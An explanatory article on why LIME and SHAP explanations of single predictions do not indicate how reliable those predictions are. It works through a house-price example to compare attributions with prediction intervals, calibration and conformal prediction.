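# Why LIME and SHAP explanations do not say how reliable a prediction is

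## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and saying how reliable it is?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, from 2017) are two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they compute a feature attribution from an already trained model without changing it. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's share of the prediction. The reasons for a prediction are different information from its reliability, so a tidy list of reasons does not show that the prediction is sound.

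Suppose a model estimates house prices, in thousands, from floor area and age. Its average prediction is 280, but for one house it predicts 350. The attribution gives +57.5 to floor area and +12.5 to age (the next section derives these numbers), which add up exactly to the prediction when combined with the average (280 + 57.5 + 12.5 = 350). The estate agent also has a 90% prediction interval of 310 to 390 for the house.

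The attribution explains the gap of 70 between this prediction and the average one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" and notes that most additive methods divide up the prediction minus a baseline, which here is 280. The interval concerns the gap between 350 and the price at which the house will actually sell. Nobody knows that gap yet, and estimating it requires a record of how far the model's past predictions were from actual sale prices, none of which appear in the sum 280 + 57.5 + 12.5.

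A buyer can use the attribution to check the inputs and the interval to decide what to bid. If the listing counted an unheated attic as floor area, the largest item in the valuation is based on a bad measurement, and she should ask for a new estimate. She cannot conclude from the attribution that an extension would add value, because most attribution methods compute associations, which Sarpong and Commey warn are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. An asking price of 420 lies outside the interval, so it needs to be justified by something the model doesn't include, such as a view or a new kitchen. An asking price of 375 is high but not unusual. The interval also shows that the house could well turn out to be worth 320, which matters if that would put her in trouble.

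Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, pointed out that a person may understand why a model behaved as it did and still be unable to gauge whether it is wrong. They proposed uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) adds that SHAP and LIME scores often do not account for the predictive uncertainty of the case being explained.

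### Intervals, coverage and calibration

The range from 310 to 390 is a prediction interval, which should contain the outcome of one new case with a stated frequency. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as an average. MacEwan University's textbook chapter *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals* illustrates the difference with used cars, using a confidence interval for the mean price of all seven-year-old cars and a prediction interval for the price of a single one. The prediction interval is wider, a point also made in Penn State's course notes, *SLR Estimation & Prediction*.

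Suppose, for example, that the prices of houses like this one follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24. Then 90% of them sell within about 40 of the mean. We can estimate the mean to within about ±4 from 100 sales, and to within about ±0.4 from 10,000. But the range for the next house stays at about ±40 however many sales we collect, because its price still depends on things particular to that sale, such as who bids and whether the cellar is damp.

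The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists among the most common mistakes the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

A credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, does give the probability that the unknown quantity lies within it. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where the analyst starts from a prior (a stated distribution of belief about the quantity) and updates it with data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* explains that the bounds are treated as random in a confidence interval, while the unknown quantity is treated as random in a credible interval. So an analyst with a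 prior on the mean price of such houses could say that, given 100 sales, there is a 90% probability that the mean lies between 346 and 354. This interval depends on the prior, so someone who rejects the prior can also reject the interval.

Machine-learning authors do not always use these terms this way. For example, Bhatt and colleagues use "confidence interval" for a forecast of 943 ± 10 crimes in a city, which is a prediction interval as the term is used here.

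Coverage is the percentage of intervals that contain the true value. If an agency issues 90% intervals for the sale prices of 1,000 houses and 900 of the prices fall inside their intervals, coverage is 90%, which matches the stated level. Calibration is the same kind of match for probabilities. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the houses to which it gives an 80% chance of selling within a month will sell within a month.

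A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model could predict the same overall frequencies for every case and be perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, an interval from 50 to 2,000 for every house would have high coverage but little use. Bad calibration still does harm. Their example is a cancer-diagnosis system that passes a case to a doctor whenever it puts the probability of its own error above 5%. If the system overstates that probability, the doctor spends time on cases it had right. If it understates the probability, some patients get unnecessary treatment and others miss treatment they need.

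Uncertainty also differs by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, two identical flats on one staircase can sell for different prices because one had two keen bidders. Data on more such sales would not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or limited knowledge of the right model. A model trained on sales of only four timber houses has little data for predicting the price of a fifth, and more sales of timber houses would help. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demand forecasts, which are uncertain mostly because of routine market fluctuation for a long-established product, and mostly because there is little past data to learn from for a newly launched one.

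The line between noise and what a model can learn depends on the data available. In *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, a study of apartment prices in Oslo, Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023) note that valuation models typically lack information such as the floor plan and the luxury of the interior. Price differences caused by floor plans are noise to a model without that information, but the model could learn some of those differences if floor plans were added to the data. An interval such as 310 to 390 combines both kinds of uncertainty, and Yapicioglu and colleagues stress that its width alone does not show whether anything could narrow it.

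### Building the interval from 99 sales

The interval in the example comes from split conformal prediction, which sets the width from the model's errors on labelled cases outside its training data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the method in its simplest form. The agency keeps 99 past sales out of the training data, uses the trained model to predict each price, and records the absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and the sale price. It then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which here is 40. The interval for any new house is the prediction plus and minus 40, so a prediction of 350 gives an interval of 310 to 390.

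The 90th smallest held-out error gives a range that has a 90% chance of containing the sale price, if the new house is the same sort of case as the rest. Under that condition, when the new house's unknown error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90/100 probability of being among the 90 smallest. Leaving ties aside, this happens exactly when it is smaller than the 90th smallest held-out error, which means that the house sells within 40 of its prediction.

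For n held-out cases and a permitted error rate α, the rule is to take the error of rank

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this gives 0.9 × 100 = 90. The "+ 1" stands for the new case, and in small samples it bites. With eight held-out sales the rule asks for the ninth smallest error, which does not exist, and the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide.

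The argument holds whatever the shape of the errors and however poor the model. A poor model makes large errors on the 99 sales, so its interval is wide. Hjort and colleagues tried the method on 26,362 Oslo apartment sales from 2016 and 2017, split equally between training, calibration and testing. Every variant came close to its 90% target overall. The narrowest intervals had a median width of about 32% of the sale price, so the example's width of 80 on a prediction of 350, or 23%, is somewhat optimistic.

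The argument requires exchangeability. The 99 sales and the new one are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged, so that nothing in the data identifies which sale is new. This holds for independent draws from an unchanging market but fails when prices rise. If prices have gone up by 15% since the 99 sales, a house that would have sold for 350 now sells for about 402, and nothing in the recipe would detect the change. Hjort and colleagues drew their three sets at random, regardless of date, and left price drift for later work. Their good coverage therefore applies to other apartments sold in the same two years and is little evidence of good coverage in the next two.

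### Ninety per cent of what?

Even with exchangeable sales, the 90% is an average, taken partly over which 99 sales the agency happened to hold out. For independent sales without ties, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that the coverage from any one held-out set follows a Beta distribution, which here has parameters 90 and 10, a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An agency with an unlucky set could get 85% coverage for years without making a mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

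The average over houses matters more to a buyer. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the method always covers group A and never covers group B, it still achieves the promised 90% coverage. A less extreme version could occur with houses. Suppose 80% of sales are standard flats, with coverage of 98%, and the rest are villas, with coverage of 58%. Overall coverage is again 90%, but a villa buyer's interval, though marked 90%, has only a 58% chance of containing the actual price.

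A method has marginal coverage if its coverage rate holds on average over cases, and conditional coverage, a stronger property, if the rate holds at each value of the features. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) is about measuring how far a method with marginal coverage falls short of conditional coverage. The plain recipe is prone to fall short because it gives every house the same ±40. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) shows the result on data with uneven noise, where the intervals contain almost every outcome in the quiet regions but miss far more than the permitted 10% in the noisy ones. In Oslo, the plain recipe, calibrated on the whole city, generally had the widest intervals and the most uneven coverage across districts, although its overall coverage was fine.

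Cotton also proves that more calibration data cannot fix this. Cotton scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. As long as the forecaster pools all errors into one distribution, the expected score stays below the best possible score by at least a fixed amount, equal to the information the features still contain about the error.

The agency can partly fix this by calibrating flats and villas separately. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that this guarantees the 90% within each group, provided the number of groups is finite, but each group then needs enough held-out sales of its own. The agency can also divide each error by an estimate of how unpredictable prices are for that kind of house, so that villas get wider intervals. In Oslo the best all-round results came from conformalized quantile regression, which starts from a model's estimates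 of the low and high ends of the price range and then widens or narrows that range to fit the held-out errors.

None of this guarantees coverage for a single house. Cotton cites a 2014 theorem by Lei and Wasserman showing that, with continuous features, a method that guaranteed coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, would need intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

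The guarantee can also fail when buyers shortlist houses by the model's valuation. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) made a similar selection from a dataset of 4,251 house sales. When it used ordinary 90% conformal intervals only for houses with high predicted prices, far more than 10% of the intervals missed the sale price.

### Three meanings of "uncertainty in explanations"

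The phrase "uncertainty in explanations" can mean three things. One is predictive uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the sale price given the features and the prediction. In the example, it is the range from 310 to 390.

Attribution uncertainty is uncertainty about the 57.5 attributed to floor area. If the agency had trained its model on another sample of sales, floor area might have received 49 or 63. A range from 49 to 63 would be a confidence or credible interval for floor area's share of the prediction. However narrow that interval was, the buyer could not learn from it how far the sale price may lie from 350. Yapicioglu and colleagues make the same distinction when they divide earlier research into work that uses predictive uncertainty to explain a model and work that tests the explanations themselves.

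Uncertainty attribution divides the predictive uncertainty, rather than the prediction, among the features. Schiller, Chiaburu and Zullich (2026) call methods of this kind "uncertainty attributions" in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) defines the output as one number per feature, the amount of prediction uncertainty that feature contributes. These numbers can differ from the ordinary attribution. Age adds only 12.5 to the predicted price, but it could account for most of the uncertainty if the training data included few houses that old. Uncertainty attribution needs a measure of uncertainty that varies from house to house, so it can't be applied to the plain conformal interval, which gives every house the same 40 whatever its features.

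## What do LIME and SHAP compute?

The shares of 57.5 for floor area and 12.5 for age come from four outputs of the valuation model. LIME and SHAP both hide or change some features of an input, record how the model's output changes, and summarize those changes as one number per feature. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to each altered copy of the input. Neither uses any house's sale price.

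### LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still be almost linear close to one input. LIME fits a linear model around that input and reports its coefficients.

*LIME*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, works through a small case. A deep decision tree labels YouTube comments as spam or not, and it gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. The explanation takes five steps:

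1. LIME makes perturbations of the comment by deleting words at random. It records each copy as a row of seven ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word that stays (the smiley counts as a word).
2. It runs the decision tree on every copy. Copies that keep "channel!" get a spam probability of 0.99, and copies without it get 0.17.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Molnar uses the share of words that remain, so a copy with four of the seven words gets 4/7, or 0.57.
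4. It fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the tree's outputs from the ones and zeros. Close copies count for more in the fit, and the surrogate may use only a few words, so that people can read it.
5. It reports the surrogate's coefficients. Here "channel!" gets 6.18, and the other words in the explanation get zero.

For another comment, "PSY is a good guy", LIME gives every word a weight of zero, because the predicted class stays the same whichever word it removes. The zeros correctly describe how the tree behaves around that comment, but they are not evidence of whether the comment is spam.

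For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys out some of them. The rest of the procedure is the same.

Step 4 needs a definition of a good fit. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the input to explain, f is the model and g is the surrogate. For each altered copy of x, z is the comment or photograph given to the model, and z′ is the row of ones and zeros given to the surrogate. So f(z) − g(z′) is the difference between the model's and the surrogate's outputs for that copy. LIME squares each difference, multiplies it by the weight πₓ(z), and adds up the results over all the copies.

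The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between the copy z and the original x. The weight equals 1 for the original and falls towards 0 for distant copies. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes.

LIME then looks for the surrogate that minimizes the sum of L and a complexity penalty, Ω(g). In the paper, the penalty is infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero coefficients, so LIME never chooses one. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Google's Inception image network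 took about ten minutes.

House data come in a table, and there is no obvious way to delete a floor area. According to the documentation of LIME's Python package, the software by default divides each numeric feature into quartiles and draws 5,000 artificial rows using statistics of the training data. Its explanation for the house would then be about having a floor area in, say, the top quarter of the market, not about its exact size. The default sampling also centres on the average of the training data instead of on the house. Molnar calls this problematic, but it makes it more likely that some of the artificial rows get a different prediction, which LIME needs to produce a useful explanation.

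LIME's default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good reason for the 0.75, and gives a one-feature example in which the effect is positive, negative or absent depending on the width.

### SHAP averages over the orders in which features become known

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a value function v. For a set of features S, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. For the house, v is 280 with no features known, 330 with floor area alone, 285 with age alone, and 350 with both.

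One way to explain the rise from 280 to 350 is to reveal the features one at a time. If floor area comes first, it adds 50 (from 280 to 330) and age then adds 20 (from 330 to 350). If age comes first, it adds only 5 (from 280 to 285), and floor area then adds 65. Nothing about the house favours one order over the other, so SHAP takes the average:

- floor area: (50 + 65) / 2 = 57.5
- age: (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5

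The two orders disagree because the features interact. Floor area alone adds 50 and age alone adds 5, so the remaining 15 of the 70 appears only when both are known. Perhaps buyers in this market pay extra for a new house mainly when it is also big. SHAP splits the 15 equally, giving 7.5 to each feature.

The average over orders is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. With ten features there are 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 sets of features, so the usual formula runs over sets:

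φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that does not include i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i when all the features arrive in random order, as Sarpong and Commey explain. With two features, each of the two possible sets has probability 1/2, which gives the plain average above.

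Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a number such as 330 has to be calculated by averaging. *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual method. The method starts with a collection of other houses, called the background data. It replaces each house's floor area with that of the house in question but keeps each house's own age, then runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs.

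Lundberg and Lee's paper instead defines v(S) as a conditional expectation, which averages only over houses that could plausibly have this floor area. The recipe above averages over all ages in the background data, including ages that are rare for such a large house. Lundberg and Lee derive it from their definition by assuming that the features are independent. According to the lecture slides of the course Interpretable Machine Learning, practical implementations use this simpler marginal version.

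The choice can change the shares. Suppose the house is new and large, and new houses in the city tend to be large. Knowing only that the house is new then suggests that its floor area is large too, so the conditional value of age alone might be 300 instead of 285. Likewise, the conditional value of floor area alone might be 335 instead of 330. The shares become 52.5 for floor area and 17.5 for age, although the house, the model and the prediction of 350 are unchanged.

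Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the marginal version for almost all uses, because the conditional one mixes up association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management, because the marginal one runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. Both objections seem right, and the choice depends on the purpose. The marginal version suits someone debugging the model, while the conditional one suits someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the likely prediction. An attribution is hard to interpret without the name of its value function.

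### Three properties and a regression

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties that they want any attribution to have.

Local accuracy means that the base value and the shares add up to the model's prediction, as 280 + 57.5 + 12.5 adds up to 350. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the model's own output, so the property holds even if the house sells for 200.

Missingness means that a feature absent from the input being explained gets a share of zero.

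Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, no matter which other features are known, its share must not be smaller in the second. Suppose the agency retrains its model, and floor area alone now brings the value to 335 while the other three values stay the same. Floor area then adds 55 or 65 depending on the order, and its share rises from 57.5 to 60, which satisfies consistency.

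Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the value function is fixed, the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. The theorem does not specify which value function to use, so it cannot show whether 57.5 or 52.5 is correct.

They also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. In one task, a sickness score was 5 when a patient had either fever or a cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty participants divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the two. In the Shapley calculation, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, which averages to 1 each. In this task and another like it, the participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method. This suggests that people find SHAP's way of dividing credit natural, at least for models simple enough to explain in a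 sentence.

The exact calculation becomes expensive quickly. Twenty features have about a million sets, and each set needs its own average over the background data. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted regression of the kind LIME uses gives the same answer, provided that the weights are right. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops LIME's penalty Ω and gives each row z′ the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

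where s is the number of ones in the row, meaning the number of known features, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. LIME's weights are highest for copies close to the original. These weights are symmetric: with four features, a row gets 0.25 if it has one or three known features and 0.125 if it has two. When s is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases.

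The house has few enough features to do the regression by hand. The two infinite weights fix the base value at 280 and force the shares to add up to 70. The other two rows each get a weight of 1/2, so what remains is to make

½ (50 − φ₁)² + ½ (5 − φ₂)²

as small as possible, where φ₁ is the share of floor area and φ₂ is the share of age. The targets of 50 and 5 add up to only 55, which is 15 short of 70. The cheapest way to make up the difference is to spread it evenly, which gives 57.5 and 12.5 again.

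A LIME-style weighting of the same four values halves the weight for each hidden feature, giving 1 to the full house, 0.5 to each row with one known feature, and 0.25 to the row with none. Least squares then gives 60 for floor area, 15 for age and an intercept of 273.3. These add up to 348.3, which is 1.7 below the model's prediction, so local accuracy fails. If each hidden feature cuts the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the coefficients become 63.6 and 18.6. Lundberg and Lee object to LIME's weights because they are a rule of thumb and the attributions depend on them.

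With many features, Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the possible sets, so two runs can give slightly different shares, as they can with LIME. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. In a linear model with independent features, the share of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value for this input and its average. If the agency's model were linear and added 1 (a thousand, in the example's units) per square metre, a house 50 square metres larger than average would get a share of 50 for floor area.

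### What goes in and what comes out

| | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | any model that can be run on new inputs | any model that can be run on new inputs |
| Case | the features of one input | the features of one input |
| Stand-in for hidden features | a perturbation rule, such as deleting words, greying out patches or drawing artificial rows | background data, meaning the features of other cases |
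| Main settings | number of perturbations, distance, kernel width, number of features K | choice of background data, number of feature sets to try |
| Output | one coefficient per selected feature, an intercept, and the fit of the surrogate | a base value and one share per feature |

The table has no row for outcomes, and the kernelshap package for R illustrates this. Its main function takes the model, the cases to explain and a background set. The package's guide recommends using 50 to 500 rows of the training data as the background set and says the cases should contain only feature columns. An agency could delete every sale price from its files after training the model, and the package would still produce the same attributions.

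The LIME package has an optional setting for training labels. Its documentation describes them as not required, and LIME can use them only to decide where to cut a numeric feature into bands. They are never the target of the regression. Confusingly, Ribeiro and colleagues also call f(z) the "label" of a perturbation, but f(z) is the model's own output for an artificial case. Nobody could supply a true outcome for that case, because a house that LIME has made up has no sale price.

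Outcomes affect the attributions only through the model, which the agency trained on past sales. Suppose the agency finds that someone mistyped the prices of the 99 held-out sales it used to calculate its prediction interval. Once it corrects them, the prediction interval of 310 to 390 will probably change. The attributions of 57.5 and 12.5 will stay the same, because the agency didn't use those 99 prices to train the model or to explain it.

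Shapley values can also divide up a quantity that depends on outcomes. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, a method whose value function is the negative of the model's expected loss against the true outcomes when only some features are known. A feature's share is then its contribution to how well the model predicts, and calculating it requires labelled data. But SAGE averages over a whole dataset, so its shares describe the model in general, not the valuation of one house.

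### A good fit to the model can go with a bad prediction

LIME includes one measure of quality. Its linear surrogate may imitate the model badly, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. The LIME package returns an R² score, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, along with the surrogate's prediction for the case.

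The weighted R² measures how closely the surrogate matches the model. In the LIME-style regression for the house, it is 0.99, and the surrogate predicts 348.3 where the model predicts 350. A user who sees "99%" next to a valuation could easily conclude that the valuation is nearly certain, but the loss is calculated without the sale price, so R² doesn't measure how close the model's valuation is to that price.

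After the 15% rise in prices imagined earlier, the house sells for about 402, but the model still predicts 350. Its outputs for the perturbations are also unchanged, so LIME, using the same perturbations, returns the same coefficients and the same R² of 0.99, even though the valuation is now about 52 too low.

A low R² is a good reason to ignore LIME's explanation, but not to doubt the predicted price. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out patches of the picture can't explain that classification, because the colour is everywhere. The model could be right about every photograph while LIME's explanations of it were useless. LIME can also fit poorly when a model is highly nonlinear close to the input, as a valuation model might be at the border of a sought-after school district.

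The LIME paper's main test of faithfulness has the same scope. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on book and DVD reviews, and limited them to at most ten features for any review. They therefore knew which words each classifier really used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is decent evidence that LIME can find what a model relies on, at least when the model relies on a handful of words. Whether the classifier was right about a review played no part in the score. (The paper also has separate experiments on whether explanations help people to decide what to trust.)

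The risk of confusion is, if anything, greater with SHAP, because the shares add up exactly to the prediction. They do so by construction, even for a model that produces prices at random from the features. The exact match also does not extend to the altered copies. With floor area alone, the SHAP surrogate gives 280 + 57.5 = 337.5, while the model's value is 330.

An explanation can be reasonable even when the prediction is wrong, as two image examples show. In Molnar's chapter, an image network labels a photograph of home-made bread in a bowl "Bagel", with a probability of 0.77. Molnar calls both the prediction and the explanation very reasonable, although the bread has no holes and so is clearly not bagels. In the LIME paper, the network's top label for a picture that includes an acoustic guitar is "electric guitar", at 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. LIME highlights the fretboard.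 Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should increase trust in the classifier despite the wrong answer, because its behavior was not unreasonable. That is a fair point, since the classifier did base its answer on the guitar. But both kinds of guitar have a fretboard, so the explanation doesn't help a user choose between them.

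## Why can a prediction interval not be read off the attributions?

When outcomes scatter more widely around a prediction, the prediction interval has to widen, but the attribution can stay the same. Suppose the agency licenses its valuation model to a second town with the same mix of houses. The model is right on average in both towns, so houses like the one it values at 350 sell for 350 on average. In the first town, their prices have a standard deviation of 24, as before. In the second town, the standard deviation is 60, because few people bid and one keen buyer can change the price a lot.

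The attributions are the same in both towns, 57.5 for floor area and 12.5 for age, because the towns share the same model, input and baseline (the background data). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature attribution method as a function of these three things. LIME also uses random perturbations, but they don't depend on sale prices.

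If prices follow a bell curve, the 90% interval is 310 to 390 in the first town and 251 to 449 in the second. Any rule that turns attributions into an interval gets the same numbers in both towns, so it must return the same interval. If it returns 310 to 390, the interval is right for the first town but contains only about half of the sale prices in the second. If it returns 251 to 449, the interval reaches 90% in the second town but is two and a half times as wide as necessary in the first. Any width in between is too wide for the first town and too narrow for the second. Prices in a third town could vary even more, so no finite width guarantees 90% coverage in every possible town.

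The rule needs sale prices from the town in question. Adding the prediction, the floor area or even the model's entire code wouldn't help, because these are also the same in both towns. With 99 sale prices from each town, the conformal recipe would give about ±40 in one and about ±99 in the other.

So no rule for reading an interval off the attributions can work in every setting. Within one town, houses with certain attributions may well be harder to value, and someone with labelled errors could learn that pattern. But the information about reliability would then come from the labels, and the pattern may not hold in another town.

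### Errors in the inputs

One source of uncertainty, error in the inputs, depends only on the model once the size of the error is known. If the recorded floor area may be wrong by five square metres, the effect on the valuation depends on how steeply the model's output changes with floor area for houses similar to this one. A user might hope to get at least this rate of change from the attribution.

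Attributions often lack the information needed to work out a prediction interval. For example, if a linear model adds 1 to a house's valuation per square metre, floor area gets an attribution of zero for a house of exactly average size, but an error of five square metres in the floor area still changes the valuation by 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result about SHAP and similar methods, whose shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It applies to model classes rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks usually are. For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling, the class contains a model that responds in each way, and the feature gets the same share in both models. In the worst case, someone who has only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess which way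 the model responds.

Attributions might work better on trained models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They tested how well attributions predict whether raising a feature would raise a network's output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing on both. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, though not on images.

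They recommend querying the model directly, which is easy here. The agency can rerun the valuation with five square metres more and five fewer. This shows how much a measuring error of that size would change the valuation, but correctly measured houses still sell for different prices, and querying the model won't show by how much.

### A feature that changes only the noise

In the two towns, the noise differs for reasons outside the data. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where a feature controls the noise. Two independent features, X and Z, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. In a housing market, Z might be the share of a building that buyers could not inspect, if this makes the price harder to predict without changing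 its average.

The best model of the average outcome is simply f(X, Z) = X, and its average prediction is 0.5. For a case with X = 0.7, the value function is 0.5 with no features known, 0.7 with X alone, 0.5 with Z alone, and 0.7 with both. X adds 0.2 whether it comes first or second, and Z adds nothing. The value of Z does not enter any of these four numbers, so the shares are the same for every Z:

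| Z | Prediction | Share of X | Share of Z | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 to 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.06 to 2.46 |

The intervals are 0.7 ± 1.96 × Z, so the last is nine times as wide as the first. The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same attributions here because the features are independent. LIME would also attribute nothing to Z, since changing Z never changes the model's output.

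Someone who sees only the prediction and the shares has to use one interval for all values of Z. The narrowest one that contains 95% of outcomes on average is about 0.7 ± 1.26. At Z = 0.1 this is more than six times as wide as necessary, and at Z = 0.9 it contains only 84% of outcomes.

A user can see Z in the input, but can't tell from a value of 0.9 how Z affects the width of the interval. In another population, the standard deviation might be 1 − Z. The best model would still be X and the shares would still be 0.2 and 0, but a case with Z = 0.9 would need the narrow interval, from 0.50 to 0.90. As Watson and colleagues point out, Z is useful for setting the width of the interval even though its share is zero. Learning how to use Z requires data on outcomes.

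Z drops out during training, before SHAP or LIME even runs. Regression models usually learn by minimizing the average squared error. If the model predicts c for a certain kind of case, the expected squared error is

Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome and E[Y] its mean. The choice of c affects only the second term, so the best prediction is the mean, however large the variance is. Christopher Bishop pointed out in a 1994 report, *Mixture Density Networks*, that such averages are a "very limited description" of a continuous outcome. For instance, if plots of a certain kind sell for 250 without planning permission and 450 with it, and half of them get permission, a model that lacks this information should predict 350, a price at which none of them sells.

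An ordinary LIME or SHAP explanation can hide differences in uncertainty between groups. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose predictions are less certain for some age groups, even though the training data are balanced by age.

Watson and colleagues checked that the effect also appears when a model learns from data. They simulated ten features, five that affected only the mean of the outcome and five that affected only its variance. They trained a model of 100 decision trees on 2,000 cases and computed SHAP values for 1,000 new ones. The values for the five variance features clustered around zero.

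Real features seldom divide so neatly, but *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in bike rentals. Whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals, but not the model's uncertainty about the day as a whole. The temperature and humidity at 6 am showed the opposite pattern. The uncertainty here is the model's own estimate, so the result depends on how well the model learned the scatter of actual rentals.

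### Classifiers that already give a probability

Classifiers seem to be an exception. If a model gives a house a 90% chance of selling within a month, its output is already a statement of uncertainty, and that probability fully describes the scatter of a yes-or-no outcome. Bishop's report supports this view, noting that in classification the averages a model is trained to predict are the class probabilities. SHAP can divide such a probability exactly among the features. If the average chance is 60%, the attribution might be +20 percentage points for the asking price and +10 for the season.

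The objection is right that if a model is calibrated, the base value and the shares add up to a trustworthy probability. But this sum is the model's output, which the agency had before it ran SHAP, and the attribution gives no reason to think that the model is calibrated. Suppose that 90 out of 100 houses with this score sell within a month in the first town, and 70 out of 100 in the second. In both towns the shares are +20 and +10, and with the base value they add up to 90%, although the true frequency in the second town is 70%.

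Watson and colleagues mention that neural networks can be overconfident, and overconfidence can make an explanation look stronger. Many classifiers work internally with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". According to the SHAP documentation, SHAP's explainer for tree models splits the log-odds among the features by default when the model is a two-class XGBoost classifier.

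Suppose a calibrated model gives a house log-odds of 1.1, which is a probability of 75%. An overconfident version of the model doubles all its log-odds, so the house gets 2.2, or 90%. Shapley values scale with the model's output, so they double too, and a feature that had 0.4 now has 0.8. The ranking of the features and the relative sizes of their values stay the same, so a user who sees only the second explanation cannot tell that the values have doubled without comparing the model's predictions with actual sales.

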